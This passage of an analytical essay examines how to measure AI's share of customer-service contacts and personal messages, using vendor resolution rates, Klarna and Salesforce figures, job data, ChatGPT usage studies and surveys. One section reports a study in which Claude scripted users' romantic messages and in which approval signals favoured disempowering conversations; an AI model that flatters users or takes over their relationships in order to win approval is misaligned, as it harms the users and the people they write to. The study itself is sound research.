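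Nobody in that discussion could say how often this happens. One participant, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited Fin's resolutions and typically found only a handful of customers who were still struggling. Another company's post, *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026), reports that many of its assumed resolutions were wrong, especially for complex or personal queries. These are anecdotes, and evidueMaker was considering building a product to audit resolutions. The error probably varies a lot with the kind of question.

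Other vendors check a conversation before counting it as resolved. Zendesk has counted an automated resolution only after 72 hours of inactivity and only if an AI evaluation finds the bot's response relevant. This excludes some bad answers, but the evaluation also relies on AI, and a relevant answer may still fail to solve the customer's problem.

Definitions also change. Until May 2026, Zendesk's automated resolution rate counted only "verified" resolutions, where additional signals confirmed a complete and satisfactory outcome. Zendesk (2026) then added "contained" resolutions, in which AI handled a meaningful request without an employee. If Zendesk had verified 40 of the 55 resolutions in the invented log and classed the other 15 as contained, the rate would have risen from 40% to 55% without any change in what customers experienced. Zendesk warned its clients to expect an increase and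 recalculated up to two years of their past data, so each client's series stays consistent. But a figure from a client's 2025 press release is no longer comparable with its 2026 figure.

Zendesk still bills only for verified resolutions, so its billing count is stricter than its headline rate. Salesforce doesn't charge for its new help agent if the customer asks for a human or leaves negative feedback, according to CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard*. Bills may be better evidence than dashboards, since the buyer has a reason to dispute each charge. But bills can also include contacts that a human employee finished. Intercom, for example, charges for some planned handoffs to an employee, although it leaves them out of the resolution rate for Fin, its AI agent.

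### Klarna's return to human support

Klarna is the best-known case of a company that replaced support staff with AI and then hired people again. It launched its AI assistant in February 2024. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that customers should always be able to speak to a person, and the company began recruiting human representatives for what he called an "Uber type" workforce. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had "overpivoted" to cutting costs. By late 2025, Siemiatkowski was telling investors that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million.

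The reversal was smaller than it sounds. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents. In posts quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption*, Siemiatkowski said an "always human" initiative would give employees more time for difficult cases and reduce outsourcing. A company can hire people for those cases while AI still answers most of the simple ones.

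It is also unclear whether AI's share of Klarna's contacts grew. The assistant's workload rose 22%, from the equivalent of 700 full-time agents at the start of 2025 to 853. Klarna's active users grew 32% in the year to the third quarter. If contacts grew as fast as users, the assistant's share may have stayed level or fallen. The number of equivalent agents also depends on how long the company assumes an employee would have spent on each inquiry. Assuming ten minutes instead of five would double the number for the same chats.

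Customer service costs are a poor substitute for a count of customer contacts. Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, according to Fintech Takes, so more than half of the fall came before the AI assistant launched. In the third quarter of 2025 the cost rose to $50 million from $42 million a year earlier, but the cost per active user fell by about 10% because the number of users grew faster than the cost.

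### Salesforce's falling resolution rate

Salesforce uses its own AI product, Agentforce, on its help site. VentureBeat reported that in mid-2025, after about a million conversations, the AI was resolving 84% of queries. According to a 2026 Salesforce press release, it had resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries. The company's website gives a resolution rate of just over 63%, with the total above five million.

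If the last two figures are both running totals, AI had resolved about 3.0 million inquiries at the time of the press release and about 3.15 million at the later count. It would then have resolved only about a fifth of the 700,000 conversations in between. Performance is unlikely to have fallen that far, so Salesforce may have changed its definition or the period that the percentage covers. Customers may also have started asking harder questions, but that alone would be unlikely to explain such a large drop.

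VentureBeat reports that the volume of Salesforce's support cases fell by only 5% while AI was resolving 84% of queries. The company's support team receives about two million requests a year, so a 5% reduction would be roughly 75,000 to 80,000 fewer cases over nine months. In that time AI resolved about 840,000 conversations, or around 11 for each case that disappeared. The number of cases might have grown without AI, so AI may have replaced more of them than this ratio suggests. But the help site gets 60 million visits a year, and many people who chatted with the AI would probably have read an article there instead of contacting an employee.

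According to HR Dive, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that the company had reduced its support workforce from about 9,000 to about 5,000. That 44% cut is several times the fall in cases. Some of those people moved to other work, and the rest of the gap between the two declines could reflect faster handling, a different mix of cases or a decision to save money. Estimates of AI's share of contacts would therefore differ greatly depending on whether they were based on staff numbers or cases.

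Salesforce has also softened its view of how much to automate. According to ITWeb, Jim Roth, who runs its customer support, said that "People still want humans" and that the company had at first focused too much on automation targets.

### What surveys add

Companies can use surveys to ask customers whether they got what they needed, rather than inferring it from their silence, as they do when counting resolutions. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* describes surveys after phone and chat contacts with its first-line support, which include a question about whether the company resolved the customer's issue. Some customers don't respond, however, and those who gave up partway through the contact may be the least likely to do so.

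Both Klarna and Salesforce say that customers are as satisfied with AI as with employees. But AI gets the easier questions, so equal satisfaction doesn't show that it answers them as well as employees would. If employees satisfy 90% of customers with simple questions and 70% of those with hard ones, and handle equal numbers of each, their average is 80%. An AI that answers only simple questions and satisfies 80% of customers would match that average, even though employees satisfy 90% of customers with simple questions.

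Business surveys by statistical offices avoid the bias of relying on a few enthusiastic companies that choose what to report, but they usually record whether a firm uses AI, not how many customer contacts AI handles. If a telecoms company uses AI for customer service and nine small shops do not, 10% of the firms use it. If the telecoms company receives 90% of the ten firms' contacts, AI could be involved in anywhere from almost none to 90% of the total. Surveys of service managers have a similar problem, because a manager who reports having "deployed" AI may mean in a small trial or across the whole operation.

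### Why call-centre jobs are a poor proxy

Employment data have the advantage of coming from outside the companies that publish resolution rates. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that the number of call-centre workers worldwide had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. Headcount fell year on year in only the last eight of the 70 quarters since 2009, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

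The timing suggests that AI has played a part. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in step with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT came out. It then stalled or declined while other office work kept growing, so a general slump in office jobs cannot explain the difference. Yet the fall of 5.3% does not mean that AI handles 5.3% of contacts. If employees handled every contact at the peak, the AI share today would be

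AI share = 1 − staff ÷ (contacts × employee time per contact)

with each quantity measured relative to its level at the peak. Staff is 0.947. If neither contacts nor handling times have changed, AI's share is 5.3%. If contacts have grown by 20%, it is 21%. If the contacts left for employees also take 25% longer, because AI has taken the easy ones, it is 37%.

Staff cuts can also overstate how much customer contact AI has taken over. Employees who use AI suggestions may finish each contact faster, so a company could reduce its staff by 5.3% while every customer still reaches a person. Older automation, such as phone menus and websites where customers can change a booking themselves, reduces jobs without any chatbot. Contacts can also decline because a product has fewer faults.

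National figures can also mislead because companies move call-centre work between countries. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding. This is compatible with the global decline Revelio found, because the Philippine figure includes IT and other business services, and some of the growth may be work that left richer countries, where the decline began according to Revelio.

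AI may even encourage such moves. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI reduces language barriers. The article compares this with automatic translation on eBay, which raised international exports by 17.5%, according to earlier research. AI could therefore increase the number of jobs in a low-wage country while also taking part in more of the conversations.

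A company's own accounts also leave out job losses among its contractors. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut hundreds of jobs by ending an offshore contractor arrangement after it introduced AI, but HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) reports that no formal layoffs appeared on the bank's own books. A study of banks' annual reports would miss those losses, but a global count of call-centre workers could capture them.

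### AI on the phone

Phone calls are harder to classify than chats, because one call can pass through a recorded menu, an AI and an employee. Salesforce's AI, Agentforce, now answers the company's support line, 1-800-NO-SOFTWARE. Callers can say what they need instead of choosing from a menu, and may still speak to a person afterwards. If AI spends one minute identifying the problem and an employee then talks for nine, AI took part in 100% of such calls but handled only 10% of the minutes.

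A company that compares AI-handled calls before and after such a change could therefore report a huge increase even though the same number of callers reach employees. Company records can also miss AI mediation. Salesforce, for example, offers real-time translation for customers' conversations with its human support engineers. Because the engineer solves the problem, the contact does not add to AI's resolution rate, even though AI has rewritten what each person reads or hears. A log that sorts contacts into "AI" and "human" would count this clearly AI-mediated conversation as human.

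AI also collects some of the customer feedback that companies gather outside support. In 2025 Klarna opened an "AI CEO Hotline", where customers give feedback to an AI modelled on Siemiatkowski. Language models then analyse the transcripts for themes and recommend actions. Klarna presents this as a faster way to hear from customers, and it may be, but a manager who reads only the summary does not see individual complaints.

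### When the customer uses AI too

The company figures above describe only the companies' side. Regulators' records show that customers also use chatbots to write complaints, and personal agents have begun to deal with companies for them. In November 2026 Klarna opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that works through WhatsApp and iMessage. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) advertises it as a way to hand over purchases and administrative tasks, including returns. The same company could thus supply both the AI that answers customers and the AI that contacts other companies for them.

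When a customer's AI agent writes to a shop's AI support agent, the shop's software may record the exchange as one with a human customer. Intercom's Fin counts a reply such as "Ok thanks" as confirmation that its answer helped, but a customer's agent might send that reply automatically, before the customer has read the answer or found out whether a refund arrived. Even confirmed resolutions, Intercom's strictest category, would then no longer show that a person was satisfied.

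Company logs will also undercount AI when customers' AI agents write to human employees. In the invented log, ten contacts involved an employee and no AI. If customers' AI agents wrote four of those emails, AI was on at least one side of 94 contacts, but the company would count 90. If AI agents also wrote 20 of the 60 messages that never reached an employee, no human took part in those 20 exchanges, and none of the eight measures would show it.

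### Test calls and mandatory reports

A fairer estimate would begin with a random sample of firms, including those that publish nothing. Trained testers would contact each firm by phone, chat and email with a fixed set of ordinary problems. They would record whether AI or a person answered, how long it took to reach an employee, and whether the problem was solved. Only this method, of those discussed here, could measure what happens to people who give up, because the testers know whether they got help.

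The number of firms tested matters more than the total number of test calls. If AI answers 60% of contacts, 1,000 test calls to 1,000 different firms would usually give an estimate within 3 percentage points. If the testers instead called 50 firms 20 times each, and each firm used either AI or people for everything, that margin would be about 14 points. Researchers would also have to weight each firm by the number of contacts it receives, so that a large bank counts for more than a florist.

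Test calls to a bank would probably overestimate AI's share if the testers have no account there, because they could ask only general questions, which AI answers most readily. Testers might also mistake a synthetic voice for a person, especially where no law requires disclosure or a firm ignores the law. They cannot tell whether an employee is reading out a reply that AI suggested, and test calls do not show how many real customers use AI agents.

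Mandatory reports could supply some of the information that testers cannot see. Each large firm would report its contacts by channel, including the number that AI handled alone, the number it passed to an employee, and the number that employees handled with AI suggestions. It would also report how many customers came back. A participant in evidueMaker's discussion described how to find these customers by matching them across chat, email and phone records, flagging anyone who returns within 72 hours or seven days of a resolution, and reading a sample to separate repeat problems from new ones. Auditors could then compare the reports with the results of test calls.

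According to HRD, two bills in the US Congress, the Keep Call Centers in America Act and a companion House bill, would require employers to notify the Department of Labor before moving call-centre work abroad. A public registry would list the companies that do so, and those companies would lose federal grants and contracts. The notices and registry would help researchers separate offshoring from automation in employment figures, but they would not show how many contacts AI handles. Both bills were still in committee in mid-2026.

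## What AI and messaging companies' records show

AI companies store what people write to their chatbots, including private conversations that text detectors and traffic counts cannot capture. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of such records, found that 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT, or about 47 million a day, were about relationships and personal reflection. Email and messaging companies see what people send one another, so they are better placed to calculate the share of human communication that AI mediates, but they have published much less.

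### How companies classify chats that no researcher reads

OpenAI's researchers studied users' messages without reading them. The company's *Download data and methodology*, which covers later data from the same project, explains that software first removes identifying details and separates each message from the user's account. A language model then gives the message one label from a fixed list of topics. The model also receives up to ten earlier messages from the conversation, because a request such as "make it shorter" means little by itself. OpenAI publishes only totals, and adds small random errors to them so that nobody can work out what one person wrote.

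David Deming, who co-wrote the study, writes on his blog, forklightning, that classifying messages is "an art rather than a science". OpenAI has published the classifier's instructions, so another team could apply them to a different set of chats. But nobody outside the company can apply them to the original messages to see how often the model mislabels a personal disclosure as a request for practical advice. OpenAI tested the labels against human judgment on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with another company's chatbot, whose users had agreed to share them. People who know that researchers may read their chats probably confide less, so good results on WildChat don't guarantee good results on personal messages.

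Labeling errors matter most for rare topics. Suppose the model labels 1.9% of messages as personal. If it correctly labels 80% of the truly personal messages and mislabels 1% of the rest as personal, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true share of 1.1%. If it correctly labels only 60% but mislabels just 0.1% of the rest, the true share is 3.0%.

### What 1.9% of ChatGPT's messages amounts to

In mid-2025, people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. About 1.9% of them, or roughly 47 million, were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4%, or 10 million, were games and role-play. Deming used the 1.9% to reject a claim in the *Harvard Business Review* that therapy and companionship were the top use of generative AI. He was right about the ranking. The claim relied on posts from forums such as Reddit, where people are more likely to describe an unusual use than a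 dull one.

Personal conversations can rank low and still be numerous. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so 47 million personal messages a day works out to an average of one per user every 15 days. But few people send such messages that evenly. If those who confided in ChatGPT on a given day sent ten messages each, 4.7 million people would have done so daily.

The multiplication also assumes that personal conversations contain as many messages as others, on average. According to OpenAI, the 2025 study picked one random message from each conversation in its sample, so short conversations counted as much as long ones. The 1.9% is therefore closer to a share of conversations than of messages. If personal conversations had three times as many messages as others, they would contain 5.5% of all messages, or about 137 million a day.

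### Why other counts of personal chats are higher

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides an independent check, using ChatGPT conversations that a panel of Americans chose to share with researchers. It analysed 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults between July 2025 and June 2026. A language model labelled health and medicine as the main subject of 10.2% of conversations. A classifier that checked every conversation for health content, including emotional support, found it in 22%. About a fifth of these, or 4.4% of all conversations, were for emotional support. People who agree to share their chats may differ from other users, but the two health figures come from the same chats and differ because the researchers asked the model different questions.

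OpenAI staff have apparently also produced a higher figure. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report about a document that an OpenAI employee gave the newspaper. According to the document, about 15% of chats were requests for life advice, and nearly half of those were about relationships and other problems between people. That would be around 7% of all chats, more than three times the published 1.9%.

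Growth in personal use may explain some of the gap, but differences in method probably explain more. If two messages in a twenty-message conversation are about an argument with a sister, a label for the whole conversation can reflect the argument, but a randomly chosen message has only a 10% chance of being about it. A question such as "how do I ask my flatmate for the rent?" could also count as practical guidance in one scheme and as an interpersonal problem in another. The 1.9% is therefore best read as the share of messages mainly about someone's relationships or inner life. The share of conversations that touch on these subjects is probably several times higher.

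### Newer figures from OpenAI Signals

OpenAI has turned the study into a regular data release called Signals. The latest edition, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), came out in October 2026 and covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all its files, which classify a million messages a month from adults' individual accounts:

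| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related, any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that looking things up accounts for about another fifth. The remaining 17% or so covers self-expression, the topic that includes relationships, and everything that fits no other topic. The 2025 and Signals percentages don't form one series, because Signals samples messages directly instead of choosing one from each conversation. Southern notes, for example, that information-seeking grew less in Signals than in the earlier data.

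Writing requests to ChatGPT have increased even though their share of messages has fallen. In the year from June 2024, work messages grew 3.4-fold and other messages eightfold, from a roughly even split, so the total grew almost sixfold. Writing fell from 34% to 24% of that total, so the number of writing requests about quadrupled. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that individual users also sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

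Signals also sorts messages by intent. OpenAI (2026) defines "expressing" as a message that asks neither for information nor for a task, such as telling the chatbot about a bad day. As a measure of companionship, this category would miss much of what people write, because "should I forgive him?" asks for information and a request to draft a reply to an ex asks for a task.

OpenAI decides which categories to publish, and it has a commercial interest in how people use ChatGPT. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* observed that a shift from work to personal use could help the company's advertising business but weaken a route to corporate sales. This is a reason to want more checks like the one from Rutgers, though it isn't evidence that the figures are wrong.

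### From drafts to messages that someone receives

The category of ChatGPT use most relevant to messages between people is "personal writing or communication", though it has attracted less attention than the 1.9%. Orland (2025), in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, reports that it made up 8% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, which is 200 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day.

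Many other writing requests also lead to AI-assisted messages. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, users ask ChatGPT to change text they supplied in about two-thirds of writing requests. Editing and critique made up 10.6% of all messages and translation 4.5%, together just over half of the writing total. A user who supplies the text has usually decided what to say, though a thorough edit can change the content too.

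None of these figures measures how many messages reached another person. OpenAI counts each prompt as a message, so someone who uses four prompts to draft an apology adds four to the total, even if they send only one version. Someone who uses one prompt to write a party invitation adds one, even if they email it to 60 guests. The records also don't identify the recipient, so a job application, a note to a grandmother and a wedding speech could all be in the same category.

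The gaps in coverage mostly make the totals too low. Signals leaves out people under 18, deleted conversations, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their chats. People with something private to discuss have more reason to delete their chats or refuse to allow training. Signals also excludes business accounts, where people draft much of their email to colleagues and customers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that this exclusion understates use at work and in education. OpenAI's data also contain nothing from companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, whose users come mainly to talk.

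Even complete chat records would supply only the numerator of the share of social interaction that AI mediates. OpenAI does not know how many messages its users write without AI help or how long they talk with friends. Its transcripts also do not show which chats replaced a conversation with another person.

### Personal messages that people seem to send as written

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from December 12 to 19, 2025, for signs that it was disempowering users. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

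A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the team mainly rated each conversation's potential to cause these three problems, from none to severe. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. Severe potential for the other two problems was rarer, but still found in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

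The rates depended heavily on the subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the problems, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average across all Claude conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in conversations about relationships, which are the most relevant here.

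Among the 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort people's actions, the most common pattern was Claude writing a complete script, and the most common subject was personal relationships. In one group of cases, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The users accepted the texts with little or no change and immediately asked for the next one. The recipient was then largely corresponding with Claude, but the dating app or phone company would have recorded an ordinary conversation between two people.

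The evidence that people sent these texts is usually indirect, since a user who answers "perfect" or "I'll send this" may still change their mind. It is stronger where people returned and described what had happened. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted out of line with their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample. One group of about 50 cases involved messages that Claude had drafted or coached, sent to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. Many senders regretted them, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

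The 0.018% is a lower bound on regretted actions, since people can regret a message without telling the chatbot. It is not an estimate of how many personal messages Claude writes, because the study had no reason to count messages people were happy with, such as a thank-you note sent exactly as Claude drafted it. The scripts are evidence that some people let AI conduct long stretches of a relationship, but not of how common this is.

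The ratings are approximate. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale, but a one-level error could turn a mild case into a moderate one and add it to the total. The first screening also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the results as precise, and expect rates to differ for other companies' chatbots.

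To see whether the problem was growing, the researchers rated over 500,000 older interactions to which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Personal topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. But the mix of users who give ratings may have changed, so the trend may not hold for all users.

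Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Approval fell below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their values or judgment. A friend who reads a draft message might object that it sounds cruel or unlike the sender, which the sender may not enjoy hearing. If companies train chatbots to earn users' approval, the chatbots may raise fewer such objections than people would.

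### Suggested replies and built-in drafts

Messaging software can count some AI assistance directly. When Gmail suggests "Sounds good, see you then" and the user taps it, Google knows that AI wrote the words and that the user sent them.

*Smart Reply* (2016), by Kannan and colleagues at Google, reported that AI suggestions assisted with 10% of all replies sent from phones in Inbox, an email app that Google has since closed. Google put the figure at 12% in 2017, when it brought the feature to Gmail. Both figures measure AI-assisted replies as a share of all replies, but they cover only phone replies in Inbox almost a decade ago.

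These percentages would be much smaller as shares of all emails or all words. If half of all emails were replies, and half of those replies came from phones, 10% of phone replies would be 2.5% of emails. The share of words would be smaller still because suggested replies are short. If ten of 100 replies were four-word suggestions and people typed 60 words in each of the others, AI would have written 10% of the replies but only 0.7% of the words. However, if a user reads a cheerful suggestion and then types something similar, AI may have influenced the reply, but Google's count would not include it.

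Gmail, Outlook, WhatsApp and the iPhone now also offer tools that draft or rewrite a whole message. A company could count how often people open such a tool, how often they insert its text, or how often they send a message containing it. Suppose people request 100 drafts and insert 60. The company could accurately report 100 uses, even if people sent only 45 of the drafts, 30 of them unchanged. A tool's availability is an even worse guide to how many messages people send with it. LinkedIn's chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, told Bloomberg in 2025 that the site's AI writing suggestions had been less popular than he expected.

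Privacy protections limit some of these counts. Meta says it cannot read the messages people rewrite with WhatsApp's tool. It could still have each phone report that its owner sent an AI-written draft, without revealing the text, much as OpenAI publishes totals but not the chats themselves.

### Personal agents

Unlike drafting tools, personal agents can send AI-delegated messages. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for customers on its more expensive plans, and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and can act without waiting for a request, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for the company's rival agent,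 Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

Ten million accounts could mean very different numbers of messages, partly because some owners will have tried Muse only once. If a tenth of the owners use it on a given day and it sends five messages for each, that is 5 million messages. If all of them use it and it sends 20 for each, that is 200 million.

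Agents also make chat records a less reliable measure of how many messages are sent. An owner might write a single prompt asking an agent to arrange dinner with six friends, and the agent might send each friend three emails. A count of prompts would record one message instead of 18. The company running the agent could easily separate AI-assisted messages from AI-delegated ones by logging which emails the owner approved before they were sent. The difference matters for human-to-human feedback, because an owner who never reads the emails may also never read the replies, and so may not notice that a friend sounds unhappy.

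### Who could measure the mediated share

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hold part of what the calculation needs:

| Company | What it could count | What it would miss | Figures it has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Suggestions, drafts and all emails sent in Gmail | Text pasted from other companies' chatbots | 10–12% of phone replies in one app, 2016–2017 |
| OpenAI | Drafts in ChatGPT and messages that Dots send | Whether people send the drafts, and what they write without AI | Topics and intents of ChatGPT messages |
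| Anthropic | Drafts in Claude | The same as OpenAI | Rates of potentially disempowering chats |
| Meta | Messages that Muse sends, and total messages on Meta's apps | Text pasted from other companies' chatbots | Number of Muse accounts |

Google and Meta come closest to being able to count the messages that involve AI, because they run both AI tools and messaging services, but their counts would still be too low. Suppose one service carries 1,000 emails. People accept a suggested reply in 100 and use the built-in drafting tool in another 50, the company's agent sends 20, and people paste text from another company's chatbot into 80 more. AI had a part in 250 emails, or 25%, but the company could identify only 170, or 17%. It might detect that someone had pasted text, but not whether the text came from a chatbot or the person's own notes.

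Connecting a chatbot to a mailbox could fill this gap for some users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced on October 27 that people can connect their iCloud mail and calendar to ChatGPT. With users' permission, OpenAI could compare ChatGPT's drafts with the emails people sent and publish the proportion that match. People who give a chatbot access to their email probably use AI more than most, so the result would overstate the share for everyone else. The comparison would still show how many drafts people send, how much they edit them first, and how many recipients each one reaches.

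## What people report in surveys and diaries

Company records cover one product at a time, and detectors need text that researchers can collect, but surveys can cover every app a person uses as well as their face-to-face conversations. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Figures like this count the people who ever use AI in a particular way, but rarely show how much of anyone's contact with others involves AI. People also hide their AI use, forget it or fail to notice it.

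### Why one US survey found 4% and another 27%

In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 49% said they ever use an AI chatbot and 24% said they use one daily, but only 4% said they use chatbots for companionship. In May, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users".

Most of the difference comes from the questions. Elon's group included people who used AI at least occasionally and had used it in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes: amusement, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, company when lonely, discussing feelings, role-playing situations they might face, and romantic chat. Amusement was the most common, at 66% of the group, followed by personal advice at 38%. Only 20% had used AI for company when lonely.

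Multiplying these figures by 27% turns them into shares of all adult internet users, which are easier to compare with Pew's:

| Purpose | Pew, share of adults | Elon, share of adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Fun or amusement | 25% | 18% |
| Emotional support or advice (Pew), personal advice (Elon) | 10% | 10% |
| Companionship (Pew), company when lonely (Elon) | 4% | 5% |

The two surveys therefore roughly agree on similar questions. Some of Elon's companion users qualified through amusement alone, but at most 62% did, because 38% had asked for personal advice. So between 10% and 27% of adult internet users had at least one purpose more personal than amusement.

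The label also suggests heavier use than the survey found. In Elon's survey, 36% of companion users used chatbots daily for any purpose, compared with about half of all chatbot users in Pew's survey. A single use in six months was enough to count as a companion user, although a Washington Post article carried by Newsday described the group as people who "regularly" used AI for emotional and social queries.

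Wording changed the answers even within Elon's survey. Among companion users, 20% said they had used AI when lonely, but 38% agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". The 38% may be too high because survey respondents tend to agree with statements, and the 20% may be too low if people were reluctant to choose loneliness from a list.

Elon also asked the companion users whether they would rather talk to AI or to friends or family. 59% preferred friends or family, 11% preferred AI, and 27% said they valued both similarly. Since the question went only to companion users, the 11% amounts to about 3% of adult internet users. These answers don't measure how often people talk to each, and someone who prefers friends may still talk to a chatbot more often because it is available at midnight. In the same group, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people.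 Only studies that follow the same people over time can show whether such conversations replace human ones.

Both samples could be unrepresentative. Pew's cumulative response rate, which accounts for people who declined to join its panel or later dropped out, was 3%. Elon used the polling firm YouGov's online panel and weighted the results to match the population. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education between people who answer surveys and people who don't, but not for differences in how sociable they are.

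### Teenagers and other countries

Estimates for American teenagers differ even more. In Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), 72% of those aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 1,458 teenagers of the same ages, conducted a few months later. In that survey, 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, 2026).

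Common Sense Media (2025) told its 1,060 respondents that AI companions are "like digital friends or characters" they can text or talk with at any time. The definition can include a general chatbot such as ChatGPT if a teenager uses it as a companion. The 72% figure includes teenagers who had tried a companion only once. About a third of teenagers had used companions for social interaction and relationships, a category that also covers role-play and conversation practice. That share is about twice Pew's 16%, but much closer to it than the 72% is.

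One question in the Common Sense survey comes closer to measuring the share of social time spent with AI. BusinessGhana reports that 80% of teenagers who used AI companions spent more time with real friends than with chatbots, while 6% spent more time with chatbots. If 72% of teenagers use AI companions, that 6% is about 4% of all teenagers. Chatbots take up more than half of the time this group spends with friends and chatbots combined, but the question doesn't distinguish other users who spend 1% of that time with chatbots from those who spend 40%.

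A newer survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 found that 86% use AI and nearly a quarter use it every day (Common Sense Media, 2026). Only 49% of adults use chatbots, but the share who use them daily is about the same as for children. The gap in overall use may be partly because "AI" covers more than chatbots.

Such differences in definition also complicate comparisons between countries. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) found that teenagers in several countries mostly use chatbots for learning and research, but a growing share, particularly in Brazil, use them for personal advice and social connection. Its definition includes Snapchat's My AI, which a teenager elsewhere might see as part of a messaging app.

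### Messages to dates, friends and colleagues

Neither Pew nor Elon lists writing to another person among the uses it reports. Pew found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, but those tasks could be drafting emails to colleagues or fixing a spreadsheet. In 2025, the dating company Match Group and researchers affiliated with the Kinsey Institute reported that 26% of the US singles they surveyed used AI to enhance their dating lives, which could include choosing photographs as well as writing messages.

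AI can also shape a conversation without writing any of it. In Elon's survey, 53% of companion users, or about 14% of adult internet users, agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people. One autistic respondent uses AI to translate conversations and plan replies. If this person speaks a reply aloud, no text detector or messaging company could record that AI had helped.

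The self-assessment tool *PAUSE* (Ul Alam, 2026) includes a more direct question, which asks people who regularly use AI how often they now draft personal or sensitive messages entirely on their own, compared with before. The answers run from "much less often" to "much more often", so they show the direction of change but not the share of messages people draft alone. Ul Alam hasn't tested the tool's reliability or validity.

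### Why the share who ever use AI says little about how much they use it

Pew's 10% figure for emotional support is compatible with almost any amount of use. Suppose each of 100 adults has 20 personal conversations with other people every week, and ten of the adults also confide in a chatbot. If each of the ten does so once a week, AI's share of personal conversations is 10 out of 2,010, or 0.5%. If each does so ten times a day, it is 700 out of 2,700, or 26%. The survey result would be 10% in both cases, so it would not reflect growth from the first level to the second.

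*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) uses phone records from 6,488 American children whose parents had installed a monitoring app, collected between September 2024 and April 2025. Half of those aged 15 to 17 had used an AI app, close to what surveys had found, but AI apps made up only 0.40% of all smartphone use in the sample. For every 100 minutes on social apps, the children spent an average of 1.5 minutes on AI apps.

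Those 1.5 minutes probably understate AI use. The researchers identified most AI use from typing, so they may have missed time spent reading a chatbot's answers or speaking to it. The data also exclude devices without the monitoring app, such as many school laptops, and are now more than a year and a half old. The averages also include a few heavy users. Among children who used AI at all, the median was 0.18 minutes a day, about 11 seconds, but the heaviest user averaged nearly three hours.

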